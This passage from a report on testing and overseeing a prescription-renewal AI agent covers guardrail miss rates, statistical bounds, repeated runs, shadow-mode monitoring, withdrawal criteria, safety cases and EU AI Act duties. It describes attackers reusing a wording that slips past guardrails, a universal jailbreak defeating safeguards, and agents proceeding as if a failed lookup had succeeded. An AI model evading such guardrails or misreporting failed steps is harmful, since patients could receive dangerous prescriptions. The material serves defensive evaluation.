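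The clinic should count an escalation as a catch only if someone will handle it in time. During the trial, it should also plant known errors among the escalated cases to measure how many its nurses miss, with a safeguard to keep the planted errors from reaching a pharmacy.

### One month of actions

Suppose a large chain of clinics runs an agent that proposes 100,000 actions a month, and one in a thousand is dangerous. The expected number of dangerous actions that run is

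actions × share that are dangerous × joint miss rate

Yang measured a joint miss rate of 5.2% for two LLM judges, which gives 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.052, or about five misses a month. For a rule layer with a judge, the rate was 1.3%, which gives about one miss a month.

| | Two judges | Rules and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Dangerous actions that run in an average month | 5.2 | 1.3 |
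| Range allowing for the size of Yang's sample | 3.5 to 7.4 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Average in a year | 62 | 16 |
| Chance of a month with none | 0.6% | 27% |

Whether 16 a year is acceptable depends on what the actions do. Sixteen duplicate reminder letters would be a nuisance, but 16 double doses could kill someone. The calculation also rests on several assumptions, and any of them could be wrong:

- The share of dangerous actions stays at one in a thousand. If a new model or a new group of patients doubles it, twice as many dangerous actions will run.
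- Real dangerous actions resemble the ones in the test. On the one collection that hadn't helped to shape Yang's rules, the rules and a judge would together miss about 5.6% if the judge independently missed its usual 10.5%, which is no better than the two judges in the table.
- Nobody is attacking. An attacker who finds one action that gets through can repeat it.
- Someone deals with every escalation. For the rules paired with GPT-5.5, the monthly figure would be 0.4 if staff handle all the reviews and 1.8 if nobody does.
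- The guardrails are always running. If the software lets actions through when the guardrails are down, a single day's outage each month adds about three dangerous actions.
- The errors are separate events. If somebody imports a faulty dose table, hundreds of dangerous actions could run in one week, even if the long-run average is correct.

Comparing the two stacks is more useful than either figure. The chain should measure the rates in its own clinics before telling its insurer to expect 16 dangerous actions a year.

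### What a clean test can prove

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that fewer than one action in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total with no second failure.

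The trials must be a random sample of the work the agent will actually do. In the clinics, about 30 of 30,000 such actions would be dangerous. If the stack stops all 30, the tester has shown only that its joint miss rate is below about 3/30, or 10%. Showing that it is below 1.3% would take about 230 dangerous actions without a miss, which would require sampling about 230,000 actions. Testers can save time by writing dangerous cases themselves, but the bound then applies only to cases like the ones they wrote.

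Other industries reached this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could demonstrate the reliability required of some safety-critical software. A requirement of fewer than one failure in a billion hours prompted the paper, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

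Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence. Engineers can extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix faults, calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, or point to good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with tests supports stronger claims than any one kind alone. Even so, they concluded that engineers had to accept that nobody could at the time validate such extreme reliability in a system that depended on complex software.

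A long clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is barely more than a half. A more optimistic starting point would give better odds, but the tester would need evidence for it from somewhere other than the trials.

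Clinics don't need a failure rate of one in a billion, and their human prescribers don't achieve one. A clinic can use a few hundred clean cases to rule out a high failure rate, but not to establish a very low one. When a rule is enforceable, testers should focus on the assumptions behind its guarantee.

The 3/n bound is weaker still when someone is attacking, because it assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the trials. Suppose a stack lets through one particular wording that turns up once in 100,000 ordinary requests. A test of 30,000 random trials has about a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the failure rate for his requests is 100%. The bound therefore applies to accidental failures, while the evidence for resistance to attacks is how much effort skilled people have spent trying to break the stack without success.

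### Repeated runs

An agent may handle a case safely in one run and dangerously in another, so testers should run each case several times. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models without guardrails on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, running each case three times per model. Two emergency physicians scored all 972 answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and rated 44 (4.5%) as dangerous.

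The dangerous answers came from 34 combinations of a case and a model. In 31 of those, at least one of the three answers was not dangerous. Running each case once would have found about 15 of the 34 on average. The physicians' scores agreed only moderately and the cases were unusually hard, so the 4.5% rate isn't an estimate for ordinary patients. But the advantage of repeating runs doesn't depend on the exact rate.

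Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times per model. These are three of the models they tested:

| Model | Average success on a single run | Tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration of its best attempts would be very misleading. Claude and Kimi are only nine points apart on a single run, but their failures are distributed differently across tasks. If Claude had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times out of 20 on only about 0.03% of them. It actually did so on nearly half, and averaged about 36% on the others. A company could restrict Claude to the tasks it performs consistently. The same restriction would leave Kimi with far fewer tasks, because it fails at least some of the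 time on most of them.

An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task could still have a failure rate of up to about 14% on that task. The simulated customers were also cooperative, and the agents had no guardrails. About 80% of failures came mainly from problems with tools, such as an agent continuing as if a failed lookup had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state.

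Repeating a case doesn't make it into several cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the uncertainty of an average success rate when a tester runs M tasks N times each:

variance = (variation between tasks + average run-to-run variation / N) / M

Running each task more times shrinks only the second term inside the brackets, whereas adding tasks shrinks the whole expression. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. A clinic that tests one patient's renewal 1,000 times therefore can't use 1,000 as n in the 3/n rule. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

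Buyers should also be suspicious of small differences between products. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 coding-agent configurations ten times on a standard set of 500 programming problems, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This happened even at "temperature 0", a setting that in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. If a vendor advertises a three-point improvement from one run, the difference may be due to chance.

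Patients also won't phrase their requests the way the testers did. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many were sensitive to rewording. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly.

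Their consistency measure is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe, and they did not test the agents against attacks. A clinic could still copy the method by wording each test renewal five different ways, including some from patients who write badly or in a second language.

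### Changes, monitoring and withdrawal

The test results apply only to the configuration tested. The clinic should fix the versions of the model, the guardrails and their instructions, and retest when any of them changes. *Persona Guardrail* notes that companies often change a working agent's instructions, tools and data sources, and that the description its guardrails enforce has to change with them. The clinic should retest most thoroughly when it adds a tool, because a new tool makes new kinds of harm possible.

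Even if the contract fixes the model version, the clinic should log which model answered each request and regularly rerun a standard set of cases, whether or not the vendor has announced a change. Yang's tests revealed both unannounced substitutions of one model for another and large swings in a single version's false alarms. The clinic should also keep some test cases secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the guardrails to pass them.

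Before the agent acts on its own, the clinic can run it in shadow mode, in which the agent and its guardrails process real requests but staff handle every one as before. Uber first ran its guardrail this way. Shadow mode tests them on the mix of requests they would face in use, without risk to patients. It doesn't show how staff will behave once they are used to the agent, or what attackers will try once an attack could succeed.

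After launch, checking a random sample of approved actions is a slow way to notice misses. Suppose the chain's reviewers examine 10% of approved actions, the share planned for the second phase of the Utah pilot. At a joint miss rate of 1.3%, they would find a dangerous action about once every eight months. If the miss rate quadrupled to 5.2%, the first month's sample would still have a 59% chance of containing none. The clinics therefore also need faster signals, such as queries from pharmacists, complaints, emergency admissions soon after a renewal, and sudden changes in how often each guardrail stops something. They can also sample more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm.

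Before launch, the clinic should write down the conditions under which it would withdraw the agent, because once it depends on the agent, it will find reasons to keep it. One condition might be any serious injury that the agent caused. Another might be two dangerous actions in one month's random sample, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the miss rate were still 1.3%. The clinic must also be able to carry out the withdrawal. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend preparing rollback procedures and incident plans at deployment. For the clinic, this includes keeping enough staff to handle renewals by hand.

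Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to regular use, and raise those minimums as the agent gains autonomy. An agent that is right 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may work well as an assistant to a doctor who checks everything, yet be unfit to act alone.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

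By this stage the clinic has test results, attack reports, staffing plans and monitoring rules. It also needs a safety case, which is an argument for why these together justify using the agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to cover a given application in a given environment. A safety case for one clinic therefore doesn't automatically apply to another.

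Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the case that an imaginary AI developer might make. Its assistant could help an untrained person cause large-scale harm, and the developer wants to show that safeguards such as classifiers and account bans keep this risk low. The main claim is that the guarded assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

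- The assistant can increase the risk beyond the threshold only by helping novices along one identified route.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

The second claim needs the most evidence. A paid red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person needs. It then uses these times to estimate how far the safeguards would slow down a real attacker. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 requests and would get two a day from an unguarded model. That takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, he needs 40 days to reach the same chance of success. The model combines this delay with an estimate of how long such people are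 willing to persist:

risk per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The developer compares this risk with the risk if the assistant didn't exist. It also promises to keep the red team working after release and to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a fix within a month would be soon enough.

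The weakest part of the argument is the model that converts hours of red-teaming into expected harm. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such harm or when they give up, and for several claims the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". The three-month result depends on the same guesses. But because the argument is written out, a reviewer can easily see which guesses matter, change one, and check whether the conclusion still holds. That would be much harder with a list of safeguards and a statement that the product is safe.

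A clinic could use the same structure but not the one-month correction period. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works poorly when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, and a single wrong prescription can injure a patient within days. The clinic would need limits on each action and a way to stop the agent within minutes. The main claim in its argument might be that no more than one dangerous renewal a month will reach a pharmacy. The least reliable part would probably be the estimate of how many dangerous renewals the agent proposes, because finding them takes a doctor's judgment.

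### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act will require parts of this procedure for systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 8 to 15 cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, as Kandikatla and Radeljić summarise. Three of these articles are the most relevant to guardrails.

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to consistently maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

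The Act doesn't set an acceptable miss rate. A provider has to judge which remaining risks are acceptable and be ready to defend that judgment, and a safety case would be a natural way to defend it. A list of guardrails alone would not show that the provider had met any of these duties.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. In the United States, NIST's risk management framework is voluntary, so a clinic there would follow it by choice or because an insurer, a state regulator or a customer insisted.
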